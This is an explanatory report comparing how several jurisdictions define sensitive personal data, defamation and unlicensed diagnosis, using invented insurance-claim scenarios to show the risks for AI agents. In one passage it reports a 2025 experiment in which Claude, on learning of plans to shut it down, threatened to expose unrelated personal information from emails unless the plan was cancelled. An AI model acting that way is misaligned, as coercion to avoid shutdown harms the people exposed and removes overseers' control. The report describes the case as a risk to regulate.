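# How notions of sensitive content differ between countries, and what that means for AI agents

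## What "sensitive" means and where an AI agent meets it

Sensitive content covers three things that legal systems single out: personal data that organisations must handle with extra care, such as a medical record; statements that are unlawful to make, such as a libel; and advice that only licensed people may give, such as a diagnosis. Countries define all three differently, and so do some states within a country, which is why lawyers speak of jurisdictions, meaning territories with their own binding rules, such as California or the European Union. A doctor or an insurance clerk mostly needs to know the rules of one jurisdiction, but an AI agent offered worldwide may handle content from dozens of them in an hour.

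### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, files, browsers and payments. The term has no fixed legal meaning in the EU. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a European Commission guidance page on the EU's main AI law, describes usage of the term as inconsistent but reports broad agreement on the core idea that an agent takes in input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment.

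Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test to choose which products to document in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They included a product only if it could do most of a task alone, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions for new tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty products met these conditions and some further ones about reach and availability. They include ChatGPT Agent, the browser Perplexity Comet, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents.

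A chatbot returns text to the person who typed the question, whereas an agent can also act through outside tools. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, has seen chatbots with no link to such tools marketed as "AI agents". Chatbots often do harm through a user who acts on the output, as Staufer and colleagues point out, but an agent can do harm directly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents therefore break an assumption behind existing regulation, that a human user always mediates what an AI system does to the world.

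A chatbot can give unlicensed medical advice or present an invented crime as fact. An agent can also open material that nobody pasted into a chat, and send messages before a person has read them.

### One claim, step by step

In an invented travel claim, a man cancels a holiday because his sister, Clara Brandt, has gone into hospital. He forwards her discharge letter to his insurer and asks the insurer's AI agent to get his money back.

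The agent first has to read the booking and some proof that Clara was in hospital on the dates of the trip, but the letter also lists her medicines, and the insurer's database holds the man's earlier claims. *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (Hahn and Alva, 2026) treats it as a central risk that an agent may itself select which data to use and open more than the task requires.

An agent can also infer sensitive information from what it reads. One medicine on the list is a common treatment for HIV, so the agent may conclude that Clara has the virus, though the letter never says so. Lawyers and engineers call information about a person that is worked out from other data "inferred data". The ICO lists the unintended inference of "special category data" (the British and EU term for personal data that the law lists as sensitive) among the new risks of agents. The agent's conclusion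 about Clara may also be wrong, because doctors prescribe some of the same medicines to people without HIV to protect them from infection.

If the agent has a memory, it can retain its conclusion after the claim is closed, and a note in the man's record may surface a year later when he asks for a quote on life insurance. An agent can also use what it read for one task for a quite different purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an extreme case from a 2025 experiment, in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude access to internal emails at a simulated firm. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the model down, and Claude threatened to disclose unrelated personal information from the same emails unless they cancelled the plan.

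Next the agent writes a summary for the file and an email to the hotel. Either may contain a sentence about a named person's illness that no human wrote. The brother may also ask whether Clara will be fit to fly in the spring, and if the agent answers, it is writing medical advice as well. Sending the email takes the sentence about the illness outside the company. MLex's *South Korean regulator explores privacy risks from emerging agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that South Korea's privacy regulator is concerned about such outside connections, including the risk that an agent's authority expands unintentionally as it links one service to another.

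Even the payment could reveal Clara's illness, because a reference giving the reason for the refund would appear on a bank statement. Payments are also hard to reverse. According to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, Singapore's 2026 framework for agents lists reversibility as one of the factors that determine risk, along with access to sensitive data.

In the EU, the main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers every stage of an agent's work with personal data. It applies to "processing", which is defined in CNPD's *Chapter I*, the text as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, to include consulting data, storing it, combining it, using it and disclosing it by transmission. According to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, whether other EU laws apply depends on the agent's field, the kind of outside action it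 performs and the people whose rights are affected, and little on its technology. The same design that answers questions about an order can come under medical device law if its purpose is to suggest diagnoses, and under the EU's investment rules if it gives investment advice.

### The people and companies around the agent

The provider is the company that develops the agent, or the language model inside it, and offers it to others. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent for its own staff or customers. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a deployer, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes people who use an AI system for private, non-professional purposes. Clara's brother is the user, the person who gives the agent its instructions. Older documents can mislead because an earlier text of the Act, which Yesiltuna (2026) compares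 with the final one, used the word "user" where the law now has "deployer".

Clara is a data subject, the GDPR's term for the person that personal data is about. She is not the insurer's customer, has asked for nothing and may not know that the agent exists. The hotel is a recipient because it receives data about her, and its staff may not know about the agent either. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their index did not, by default, disclose to users or outsiders that they were AI. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people.

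The provider is often two companies. Gardhouse and colleagues separate the provider of the underlying model from the provider of the finished system, and see a gap between what each knows. The model's developer has the most technical expertise but cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular business. The insurer knows the business but has little insight into the model.

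Data protection law classifies the same organisations differently, by their role in processing data. The controller determines why and how the data are processed, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. The ICO expects these roles to be hard to assign when several companies contribute to one agent, but it states clearly that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate.

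### Three senses of "sensitive"

Suppose that the agent's email to the hotel contains the sentence "Clara Brandt has HIV."

In the first sense, "sensitive" describes information whose handling is restricted. Under the GDPR, data concerning health are personal data that relate to a person's physical or mental health and reveal something about their health status. They belong to the special categories of data, for which the AI Act refers to the GDPR's list. The insurer is not excused if the sentence is true, because the hotel has then learned something that Clara may have told nobody.

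The word can also describe a statement that is unlawful to make, and in this sense it matters whether the statement is true. Pospis Law's *Defamation Claims, Arising From Instagram Posts Regarding Affair, Survive Dismissal* (2026) quotes a January 2026 ruling that defines defamation in New York as a false statement of fact that tends to expose a person to "public contempt, ridicule, aversion or disgrace". Someone other than the injured person must also receive the statement. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of an American law textbook, calls this requirement publication, and an email to a hotel would meet it.

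The injured person must normally claim a specific financial loss as well. New York Appellate Digest (2018) lists four exceptions: statements that accuse someone of a serious crime, tend to injure them in their trade or profession, attribute a "loathsome disease" to them, or impute unchastity to a woman. HIV falls under "loathsome disease". In *Nolan v State of New York* (2018), decided by the Appellate Division, First Department, a state agency had printed a stock photograph of the model Avril Nolan beside the words "I am positive+". She did not have HIV, and the judges found that the advertisement met the standard for defamation without proof of loss, as ABA Journal's *Model wrongly thought to be HIV-positive through use of stock photo* recounts. If Clara takes her medicine only as a precaution, the agent has made the same mistake about her as the state agency made about Nolan.

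Finally, "sensitive" can describe advice that only licensed people may give. In California, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038* defines "diagnose" broadly, to include any undertaking, by any method or device and with or without payment, to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it an offence to diagnose without a certificate or other legal authority, with penalties that include a fine of up to $10,000. An agent that infers a disease from a list of medicines is doing something close to what section 2038 describes, though a court may or may not apply these sections to software or to the company behind it.

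So a single email could disclose health data, defame Clara and rest on an unlicensed diagnosis. The rules above come from three jurisdictions and would all apply only if the email fell under all three, but an agent cannot tell from the four words which rules to expect.

If Clara types the same words to her brother the day after her doctor gives her a positive result, none of the three rules applies to her. The GDPR does not cover a natural person's purely personal or household activity, the sentence is true and so cannot defame anyone, and Clara is passing on a diagnosis that a doctor made. The household exemption covers only natural persons, so an insurer whose agent stored the message could not rely on it.

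A filter that searched for disease names would treat both messages alike. To tell them apart, an agent has to know who is writing to whom, what evidence the writer has, and whether the sentence is true.

### What the law protects and what people mind

What the law treats as sensitive often differs from what people find private or offensive. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped to prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their work and hobbies in a mildly humorous way, and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. People share this kind of news casually, but Lindqvist was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450), partly for processing sensitive data. On her appeal, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) that a reference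 to a person's state of health counts as health data, and that her pages did not qualify as a purely personal activity. The case arose under a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced.

The law can also give less protection to information that people consider more private. In 1991 the *National Enquirer* reported that the publicist Chen Sam had cancer, news that many people would guard far more closely than a sore foot. But a New York appeals court declined to call cancer a "loathsome disease" and ruled for the newspaper, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 1996). This left a false report of cancer outside the category that later covered a false report of HIV. The category reflects old stigma more than anyone's present sense of privacy, and Nolan herself relied on it while objecting to the word "loathsome".

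An offensive remark isn't necessarily illegal either. Under the New York definition, only an assertion of fact can be defamatory, so a patient who calls her surgeon the most disagreeable man in the city insults him without breaking the law. An agent built only to avoid giving offence might block that remark but allow the one about the injured foot.

### The insurance example

To compare countries on the same facts, this report uses an invented case in which an insurer has a single agent serving customers in Nairobi, Berlin, Seoul and Los Angeles. In each city, a customer has the same file and makes the same requests.

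Her file holds her marital status, her children's names, her bank balance, a pharmacy receipt and her husband's criminal conviction. She is due a payout from the insurer, and she asks the agent to do four things:

1. send the file to her employer;
2. say whether she should stop a medicine;
3. say where to invest the payout;
4. post online that her doctor was drunk.

The insurer is the deployer and the customer is the user. She, her husband and her children are all data subjects, though only she is using the agent. Her employer would be the recipient of the file. The post would be about the doctor, who is not part of the conversation, and anyone online could read it. Nothing in the file shows whether the doctor was drunk.

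## Personal data that the law lists as sensitive

The customer's file in the insurance example holds five items, and no two of the four cities treat all five the same way. Her children's names are sensitive data in Nairobi but ordinary personal data in Berlin, where the insurer still needs a lawful reason to use them but faces no stricter conditions. Her husband's conviction falls under a special rule in Berlin because EU law has one for criminal records, which Kenya's list of sensitive data leaves out.

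Nearly every statute lists health and religion as sensitive. The statutes differ mainly on money, family, crime and identity numbers.

### The European list and the laws that follow it

Article 9 of the GDPR (European Union, 2016) covers data that reveal a person's race or ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The list doesn't include bank balances, marriages or children's names. Criminal convictions aren't on it either, but Article 10 allows organisations to process data about them only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it.

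Nigeria (2023) kept close to this model in its Data Protection Act, which lists much the same traits and mentions neither money nor crime. Unlike in the EU, the regulator may add categories to the list, after considering the risk of significant harm, people's reasonable expectation of confidentiality and how well the general rules already protect them. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *General Application and Implementation Directive* (2025) sets out detailed rules, so anyone checking what counts as sensitive in Nigeria has to look beyond the Act.

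South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (POPIA, 2013) puts criminal behaviour on its main list of sensitive data, which it calls "special personal information". This includes alleged offences and any proceedings about them. The Act treats financial history as ordinary personal information.

POPIA also protects companies. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in South Africa* confirms that the law's definition of personal information covers existing "juristic persons". Read together, POPIA's definitions appear to make an allegation of fraud against a company special personal information about that company. An agent that collects press reports on a supplier could therefore be handling sensitive data under South African law, whereas the GDPR protects only natural persons and would apply only to the people named in the reports. The practical effect is limited, because POPIA lets organisations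 process information about criminal behaviour if they obtained it lawfully.

The European pattern was already dominant when Wang and Jiang (2017) compared 92 jurisdictions in *The Defining Approaches and Practical Paradox of Sensitive Data*, using summaries in a law firm's handbook. They found a definition of sensitive data in 74 jurisdictions, of which 72 listed health, 71 religion and 69 political opinions. Forty listed criminal records, nine listed marital or family matters, and only four listed financial data. Wang and Jiang trace the common core to human dignity and non-discrimination.

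They concluded that legislators should add financial data to the lists of sensitive data. In the 200 largest data breaches they could find from 2004 to 2016, card and bank details made up about 38% of the lost records. Health records made up about 1% (the paper prints 0.1%, but its counts give the higher figure).

The breach figures are weak evidence that the law should list financial data as sensitive. They count records without measuring the harm from each loss, and a stolen medical history can't be replaced the way a bank can replace a card number in a week. Listing financial data might not have prevented the thefts either, since the GDPR already requires security appropriate to the risk for all personal data. The better argument for listing it is that a balance or a debt can expose someone to fraud, pressure or shame even when nobody has stolen the data.

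The 2017 totals are also out of date. Wang and Jiang recorded Egypt and Indonesia as having no definition, but Egypt passed a law in 2020 and Indonesia in 2022, and both laws list financial data as sensitive. Kenya and Uganda were not in the sample. India, which was among the 74, has since moved in the opposite direction.

### Family and property in Kenya, finance in Uganda

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) has one of the broadest lists. Section 2 covers race, health, belief, genetic and biometric data and sexual orientation. It also covers property details, marital status and "family details", including the names of a person's children, parents and spouse or spouses. It does not name political opinions or trade union membership, although "conscience" and "belief" may cover some political views.

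The Act doesn't define "property details". A land title is an obvious example. A bank balance is also property in the ordinary legal sense, so a cautious insurer would treat it as sensitive, although the wording could be read to exclude it.

Kenya's list of sensitive data covers much routine office work. An emergency contact form, a family insurance policy and an email that names someone's wife all contain sensitive data there. A filter built around the European categories would not flag any of them.

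Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act* (2019) restricts "special personal data" about religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinion, sexual life, financial information, and health status or medical records. The list omits race, biometric data and criminal records. Marital status appears only in the Act's definition of ordinary personal data, so it is sensitive in Kenya but not in Uganda. A bank statement is clearly sensitive in Uganda and arguably in Kenya too.

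Kenya and Uganda both have separate rules for children's data. Kenya forbids processing a child's personal data unless a parent or guardian consents and the processing protects the child's rights and best interests. Uganda also requires a parent's or guardian's consent, with exceptions for legal duties and research. South Africa also bans processing children's information, with listed exceptions. The GDPR has no such ban, but it requires parental consent for some online services that younger children use.

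### China, Japan, South Korea and India

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) defines sensitive information by the harm its misuse could cause. Article 28 covers information that, if leaked or used illegally, could easily harm a person's dignity or gravely harm their personal or property security (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021, in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*). The article's examples include biometric characteristics, religious beliefs, "specially-designated status", medical health, financial accounts, location tracking, and any personal information about a child under 14.

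Because these are only examples, other information can qualify if it meets the harm test. The law does not name race or sex life, but a leak of either could plainly injure someone's dignity. This flexibility also makes it uncertain whether some kinds of information qualify. Yin (2023), in *Whether Personal Credit Information is Sensitive Personal Information?*, examines the disputed case of credit information, which a 2020 national standard named as sensitive but the 2021 law did not.

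A newer standard, in effect since November 2025, narrows the definition and takes some types of data off the list, according to DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025). But the standard is only recommended, as Morgan Lewis' *China’s New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) notes, and Linklaters' guide *Data Protected PRC*, updated in June 2026, still describes the PIPL as the main data protection statute. A company can use the standard as a guide to what officials expect, but it would be unwise to treat an item's absence from the standard as proof that Article 28 does not cover it.

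Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information defines a class of "special care-required" information to prevent discrimination and prejudice. The list includes race, creed, medical history and criminal record. It also includes two items that European readers may not expect, social status and the fact of having been the victim of a crime. Social status means a position that a person cannot easily leave behind, such as family origin, and does not include an ordinary job title. An agent summarising a burglary claim in Osaka would be handling sensitive data if the claim identified the victim.

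South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives special protection to two classes of data. "Sensitive information" covers ideology and belief, union and party membership, political opinions, health and sex life. A presidential decree adds genetic data, criminal history, biometric data used for identification, and racial or ethnic origin. The Act separately restricts "unique identifying information", which covers resident registration, passport, driving licence and alien registration numbers. Someone could use these numbers to connect records from many databases or impersonate the holder, even though the numbers reveal little about the holder's character.

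India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not define a separate class of sensitive data. The same basic rules cover a shoe size and an HIV test result, though the Act adds special duties for data about anyone under 18. The government may still consider the sensitivity of the data organisations process, along with its volume, when deciding which of them should carry heavier duties.

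This was a deliberate break with India's 2011 rules on sensitive personal data, which cover passwords, bank account and payment card details, health conditions, medical records, sexual orientation and biometric information. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, the main duties of the 2023 Act begin in May 2027, and the older provision that supports the 2011 rules lapses at the same time. Until then, bank details keep their special status, which a company that read only the 2023 Act would miss.

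### The United States: who holds the data, where, and how much

Most of these laws classify the information itself as sensitive, whereas American federal law more often bases protection on which organisation holds it. The privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) bind health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, and the companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA covers a prescription record in a pharmacy's computer. If the patient uploads a photo of her receipt to a budgeting app, HIPAA does not normally cover the app's copy, though other laws may.

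The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) takes the same approach to financial data. It covers non-public personal information that financial institutions, including insurers, hold about their customers. These institutions must generally notify customers and let them opt out before sharing the information with unaffiliated companies. GLBA covers a bank balance in an insurer's file but usually not the same balance in a landlord's file.

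States have added their own lists. California's privacy act, the CCPA, covers government identity numbers, precise location, race, religion, union membership, immigration status, genetic and neural data, and the contents of private messages not meant for the business. It also covers health information that a business collects and analyses, biometric identification, and information about sex life or sexual orientation. An account or card number is sensitive only together with a password, code or other credential that gives access to the account, so a balance alone is not sensitive. Regulations in force since January 2026 add personal information about anyone the business knows is under 16.

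Other states' lists differ too. Oregon and Connecticut, like Japan, include a person's status as a crime victim. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a business processes sensitive data, and Maryland bans its sale. A company designing an agent to follow American privacy law would have to work out which state's law it meant.

In 2025 the Justice Department added a different kind of rule, which treats large collections of Americans' data as a matter of national security. It restricts deals that would give access to such data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies linked to them. It forbids some deals, such as the sale of data by brokers, and allows others, such as contracts with suppliers, if the parties meet security requirements.

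Most of the rule's thresholds depend on how many people or devices the data covers over twelve months:

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as names tied to device numbers | 100,000 people |

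The Justice Department's rule still applies when the data is encrypted or the names are removed, whereas privacy law usually lets truly anonymous data be used freely. One pharmacy receipt does not trigger the rule, but an agent that read one receipt for each of 10,001 customers would have assembled a bulk collection. The rule does exempt transfers that ordinarily accompany financial services, which would cover part of an insurer's work.

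### What the label changes

The GDPR lets organisations process ordinary personal data on any of six grounds. These include that a contract with the person requires it, and that the organisation has a legitimate interest which the person's own interests do not override. Article 9 bans processing of the special categories, with ten exceptions, and neither of those two grounds is among them. The insurer in Berlin can use its customer's bank details to pay her because the contract requires it. To use her pharmacy receipt, it also needs one of the exceptions, such as her explicit consent or the need to establish a legal claim.

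An organisation that processes special categories of personal data or criminal records on a large scale must assess the risks to people before it starts. It must also appoint a data protection officer if this processing is part of its core activities. EU member states may add their own conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so a practice that is lawful in Ireland may not be lawful in Germany.

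Under the GDPR, criminal records are in one respect harder to use than health data. Article 9 lists explicit consent as an exception to its ban on processing health data. Article 10 allows criminal records to be processed only under official control or when a law authorises it, so the convicted person's consent is not enough by itself.

The EU may add exceptions to its rules on sensitive data. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) sets out the GDPR with the changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One new exception would cover special-category data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove any such data it found or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop the system from revealing it. The exception would help a provider whose training data contained stray medical details,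 but it would be of little use to an insurer that deliberately gave its agent a file of pharmacy receipts.

POPIA is less strict with insurers. It also bans processing health information by default, but it lets insurers process this information when they need it to perform an insurance agreement or enforce rights under one. They can also use it to assess a risk, unless the customer objects. They must keep it confidential. The same receipt that requires explicit consent or another exception in Berlin may require no consent in Johannesburg, even though both laws label it sensitive.

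Under section 30 of Kenya's Act, consent is a ground for processing personal data in general, but it is not among the main grounds in section 45 for processing sensitive data. Those grounds cover legal claims, data that the person has obviously made public, vital interests, the work of certain non-profit bodies, and the obligations and rights of the controller or the data subject.

On a strict reading, the insurer would need a reason from section 45 even if a customer in Nairobi had ticked a consent box. On a more lenient reading, section 45 adds grounds for processing and leaves consent as a valid one. An insurer can partly avoid the question, since handling a claim arguably carries out its obligations to the customer. Section 46 limits the processing of health data to healthcare providers and people under a legal duty of secrecy or confidentiality, so an insurer that relied on an agent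 to read medical records would want to show that such a duty covered the work.

Uganda allows special personal data to be processed with freely given consent. Performing a contract is a ground for processing ordinary data, but it is not among the exceptions for special data. A bank in Kampala that wants to analyse a customer's spending would therefore do best to ask for her consent, even if the analysis is part of the service she signed up for.

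China and South Korea rely heavily on separate consent: a person must agree to the use of sensitive data separately from the general terms, so a single "I agree" button at registration is not enough. In China, the company must also explain why it needs the information and how using it could affect the person. For a child under 14, it needs a parent's or guardian's consent and must have special handling rules. South Korea allows processing without consent where a statute requires or permits it, but a company needs specific legal authority to process resident registration numbers, even if the holder consents.

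Separate consent is awkward for an agent, which may not know in advance what a document contains. A customer who uploads a folder marked "travel" may have included a psychiatric report. To comply, the agent would have to recognise the report, stop, and ask for separate consent to process it.

There is also a dispute over whether China always requires separate consent for processing sensitive information. Article 13 of the PIPL lists situations in which a company needs no consent, such as when it must process data to fulfil a contract. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information without repeating those exceptions. It can be read as applying only when the company relies on consent as its legal basis, or as applying every time. The cautious course is for an agent to ask for consent even when one of the exceptions might apply.

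Japan's main restriction is that a business generally needs consent before it obtains special care-required information. The business also may not share this information with third parties merely because the person has not opted out, although the law allows this for some ordinary data.

California's law is the least restrictive of these. A business can collect and use sensitive information without asking first, but consumers may tell it to limit the use to what is necessary for the service they requested and a few other permitted purposes. This right covers only information that the business handles in order to infer characteristics about the consumer. It therefore applies when an agent searches receipts for signs of chronic illness, but may not apply when an agent only forwards a receipt.

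### The insurance file in four cities

The customer asks the agent to send her whole file to her employer. Her request can count as consent for information about herself if it meets the local standard. Consent must be explicit in Berlin and separate from other consents in Seoul. In Nairobi, the doubt about section 45 remains.

The conviction is information about her husband, and she cannot consent on his behalf. In Seoul the insurer would need his separate consent or a statute that allowed the disclosure. In Berlin even his consent would not be enough alone. Kenya's list does not include convictions, but the Act still requires an ordinary ground for disclosing one, and her husband's name is a sensitive family detail. An agent that checked only whether the user had requested the disclosure would make the same mistake in all three places.

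Checking only the general lists would miss other laws that may apply to the file. South Korea's list does not include the bank balance, but a separate statute on credit information probably requires the insurer to get the customer's consent before passing it on. In Los Angeles, GLBA and California's insurance privacy law will probably govern most of the file instead of the CCPA, which exempts data covered by GLBA. If the insurer is a health insurer, HIPAA may also apply to the receipt, in which case the insurer would generally need the customer's written authorisation before sending it to her employer.

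The table classifies each item under each place's general data protection law. "Ordinary" means that the law does not list the item as sensitive, not that the agent is free to send it. Only the pharmacy receipt can count as sensitive in every column.

| Item in the file | Nairobi | Berlin | Seoul | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Sensitive | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
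| Children's names | Sensitive; a parent must consent if they are minors | Ordinary | Ordinary | Sensitive if the insurer knows they are under 16, otherwise ordinary |
| Bank balance | Probably sensitive, as "property details" | Ordinary | Ordinary, but probably under the credit information statute | Ordinary, but under GLBA in an insurer's file |
| Pharmacy receipt | Sensitive, as health data | Sensitive, as health data | Sensitive, as health data | Sensitive if the insurer analyses it, though insurance or health privacy law may apply instead |
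| Husband's conviction | Ordinary, though his name is a sensitive family detail | Special rule for criminal records (Article 10) | Sensitive, as criminal history | Ordinary |

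## When ordinary information becomes sensitive

The customer's marriage is ordinary personal data in Berlin, because marital status isn't on the EU's list of sensitive data. But her file also names her husband, and a spouse's name and sex are usually enough to deduce a person's sexual orientation, which is on the list. Information can also become sensitive because of who receives it. Most people readily give a pharmacy receipt to an insurer but would not want their manager to see it.

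### Three rulings on inferred data

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. One director refused to file. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special-category data, because a reader could infer sexual orientation from it by comparison or deduction.

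Case C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta, which collected data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. Some of those sites, such as gay dating sites and the websites of political parties, can reveal a visitor's sexual orientation or political views. The Court held that Article 9 applies when such data reveal a listed trait, even if the conclusion is wrong and the company never meant to draw it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban.

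On that reasoning, the agent's guess that Clara Brandt has HIV would be special-category data even if the guess is wrong and she takes the medicine only as a precaution. The insurer could not defend itself by saying that it never wanted this information.

In C-21/23 (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that a customer's name, delivery address and medicine order are health data even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. The case began when a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court disagreed with its adviser, the Advocate General, who thought the link between a buyer and an illness was too uncertain because people also buy medicine for their families or to keep at home in case they need it.

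Read literally, these rulings cover many everyday records. A family insurance policy that names two spouses could be special-category data, and so could an order for cough syrup.

### One inference in four legal systems

The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gives the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. The company notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime, and infers an illness she has never mentioned. In the EU, the inferred illness is health data. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives a similar example, a political opinion inferred from someone's browsing history.

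California's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business drew them from public records. The right to limit the use of sensitive information depends on whether a business is trying to infer something about a person. The courier company could therefore probably use its phone data to plan routes without triggering that right, but searching the data for signs of illness would trigger it.

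China's law lists location tracking as sensitive, so it covers the clinic visits even if no one has drawn a conclusion from them. The 2025 national standard also recommends that companies consider ordinary items in combination, so a set of items can be sensitive even if no single item is.

Kenya's Act defines sensitive data as data "revealing" a listed trait, much like the European text, and leaves open how strong an inference must be. It goes further for health data, which it defines to include data that associate a person with the provision of specific health services. This could cover a log of clinic visits even if no one has inferred an illness from it.

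An agent that sorts a courier's receipts by address could therefore be handling sensitive data in Nairobi as soon as it opens the folder. In Los Angeles, whether the data counted as sensitive would depend largely on what the agent was trying to find out.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU came close to reversing the Court's approach. A draft of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. PYMNTS reported that it kept extra protection only for data that "directly reveals" a listed trait and excluded anything inferred by comparison or deduction. A record of weekly visits to a mosque would probably have lost its extra protection, although the statement "I am Muslim" would have kept it. The draft's wording echoed the Court's rulings, and Bateman thought it was reasonable for the campaign group noyb to call the draft a direct attempt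 to overturn them.

*Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects to narrowing the definition of sensitive data because modern discrimination works through inference. An employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women doesn't need a doctor's letter if an algorithm can guess from their shopping who is pregnant. The Commission removed the narrowing before it published the package. The chair of the EU's data protection authorities was "quite relieved", according to *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025). Briefings that still include the change are describing the leaked draft.

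The published package did contain a new definition of personal data. Under it, information about a person would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify that person, even if someone else could. Suppose the insurer replaces each customer's name with a code before its agent sends files to an outside model provider. If the provider had no way to match the codes to names, it might have been able to treat the files as outside the GDPR.

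*Simplification that Delivers* (2026), by CIPL, a policy centre that works on data regulation, supports a definition of this kind. It cites a recent ruling in which the Court accepted that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's wording. They wanted the law to define "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

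The member states sided with the authorities. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the present definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. It would also allow sensitive data to be used for biometric verification and for training AI models, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) adds that companies could cite their legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI on personal data, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

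None of this is law yet. Before negotiations can begin, the European Parliament must settle its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. According to noyb's *Ranking*, members had by then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts. A company designing an agent now should assume that inferred data can be special-category data in the EU and that this will not change for some time.

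### The receipt and the employer

Unlike the Court's rulings, which deal with what information reveals, contextual integrity deals with where it travels. The theory, which the American scholar Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, describe each flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transmission, meaning the terms on which the information passes. They argue that nobody can tell whether a flow is proper if one of these is missing.

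The theory separates two flows of the pharmacy receipt that a list of data types would treat alike:

| Parameter | To the insurer, for a claim | To the employer, with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer | The insurer's agent |
| Recipient | The insurer | Her employer |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | Medicine, price and date | Medicine, price and date |
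| Condition of transmission | In confidence, to settle the claim | At her request, with no limit on later use |

The employer can promote or dismiss her and has no obvious need to know what medicine she takes. In Germany, the sick note that reaches an employer gives the dates of absence but not the diagnosis, so sending the name of a medicine would break an established norm. Sending the same receipt to a company doctor bound to secrecy might be appropriate. If she only wanted her employer to refund the cost, the price and date would probably be enough.

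Her own request matters, since the subject's wish can be one condition for passing on information. But it isn't enough on its own, because her employer may have pressed her for the file or she may have forgotten what is in it. A sensible agent would tell her that the file includes a receipt for medicine and ask whether her employer needs that receipt.

Under contextual integrity, a new flow of information that breaks an existing norm can still be justified. The theory requires comparing the new practice with the old by asking who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness, and whether the change serves the purpose of the setting. An agent that told canteen staff about a worker's nut allergy, for example, would disclose health data to people who don't normally receive it, but the disclosure might be justified.

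The main difficulty is finding the norms. A company can download a statute, but it has no comparable text to consult on what people in Nairobi or Seoul expect an employer to know about a worker's health.

### Whether lists still work

Contextual integrity gives a reason to doubt lists of sensitive data, and the spread of inference gives another. The American law professor Daniel Solove makes the case against them in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), which runs roughly as follows:

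1. The law gives extra protection to data that reveal a listed trait, and revealing includes supporting an inference.
2. Combined with other data, almost any item can support an inference about a listed trait.
3. So almost all personal data should receive the extra protection.
4. A label that fits almost everything cannot tell anyone where to take extra care.
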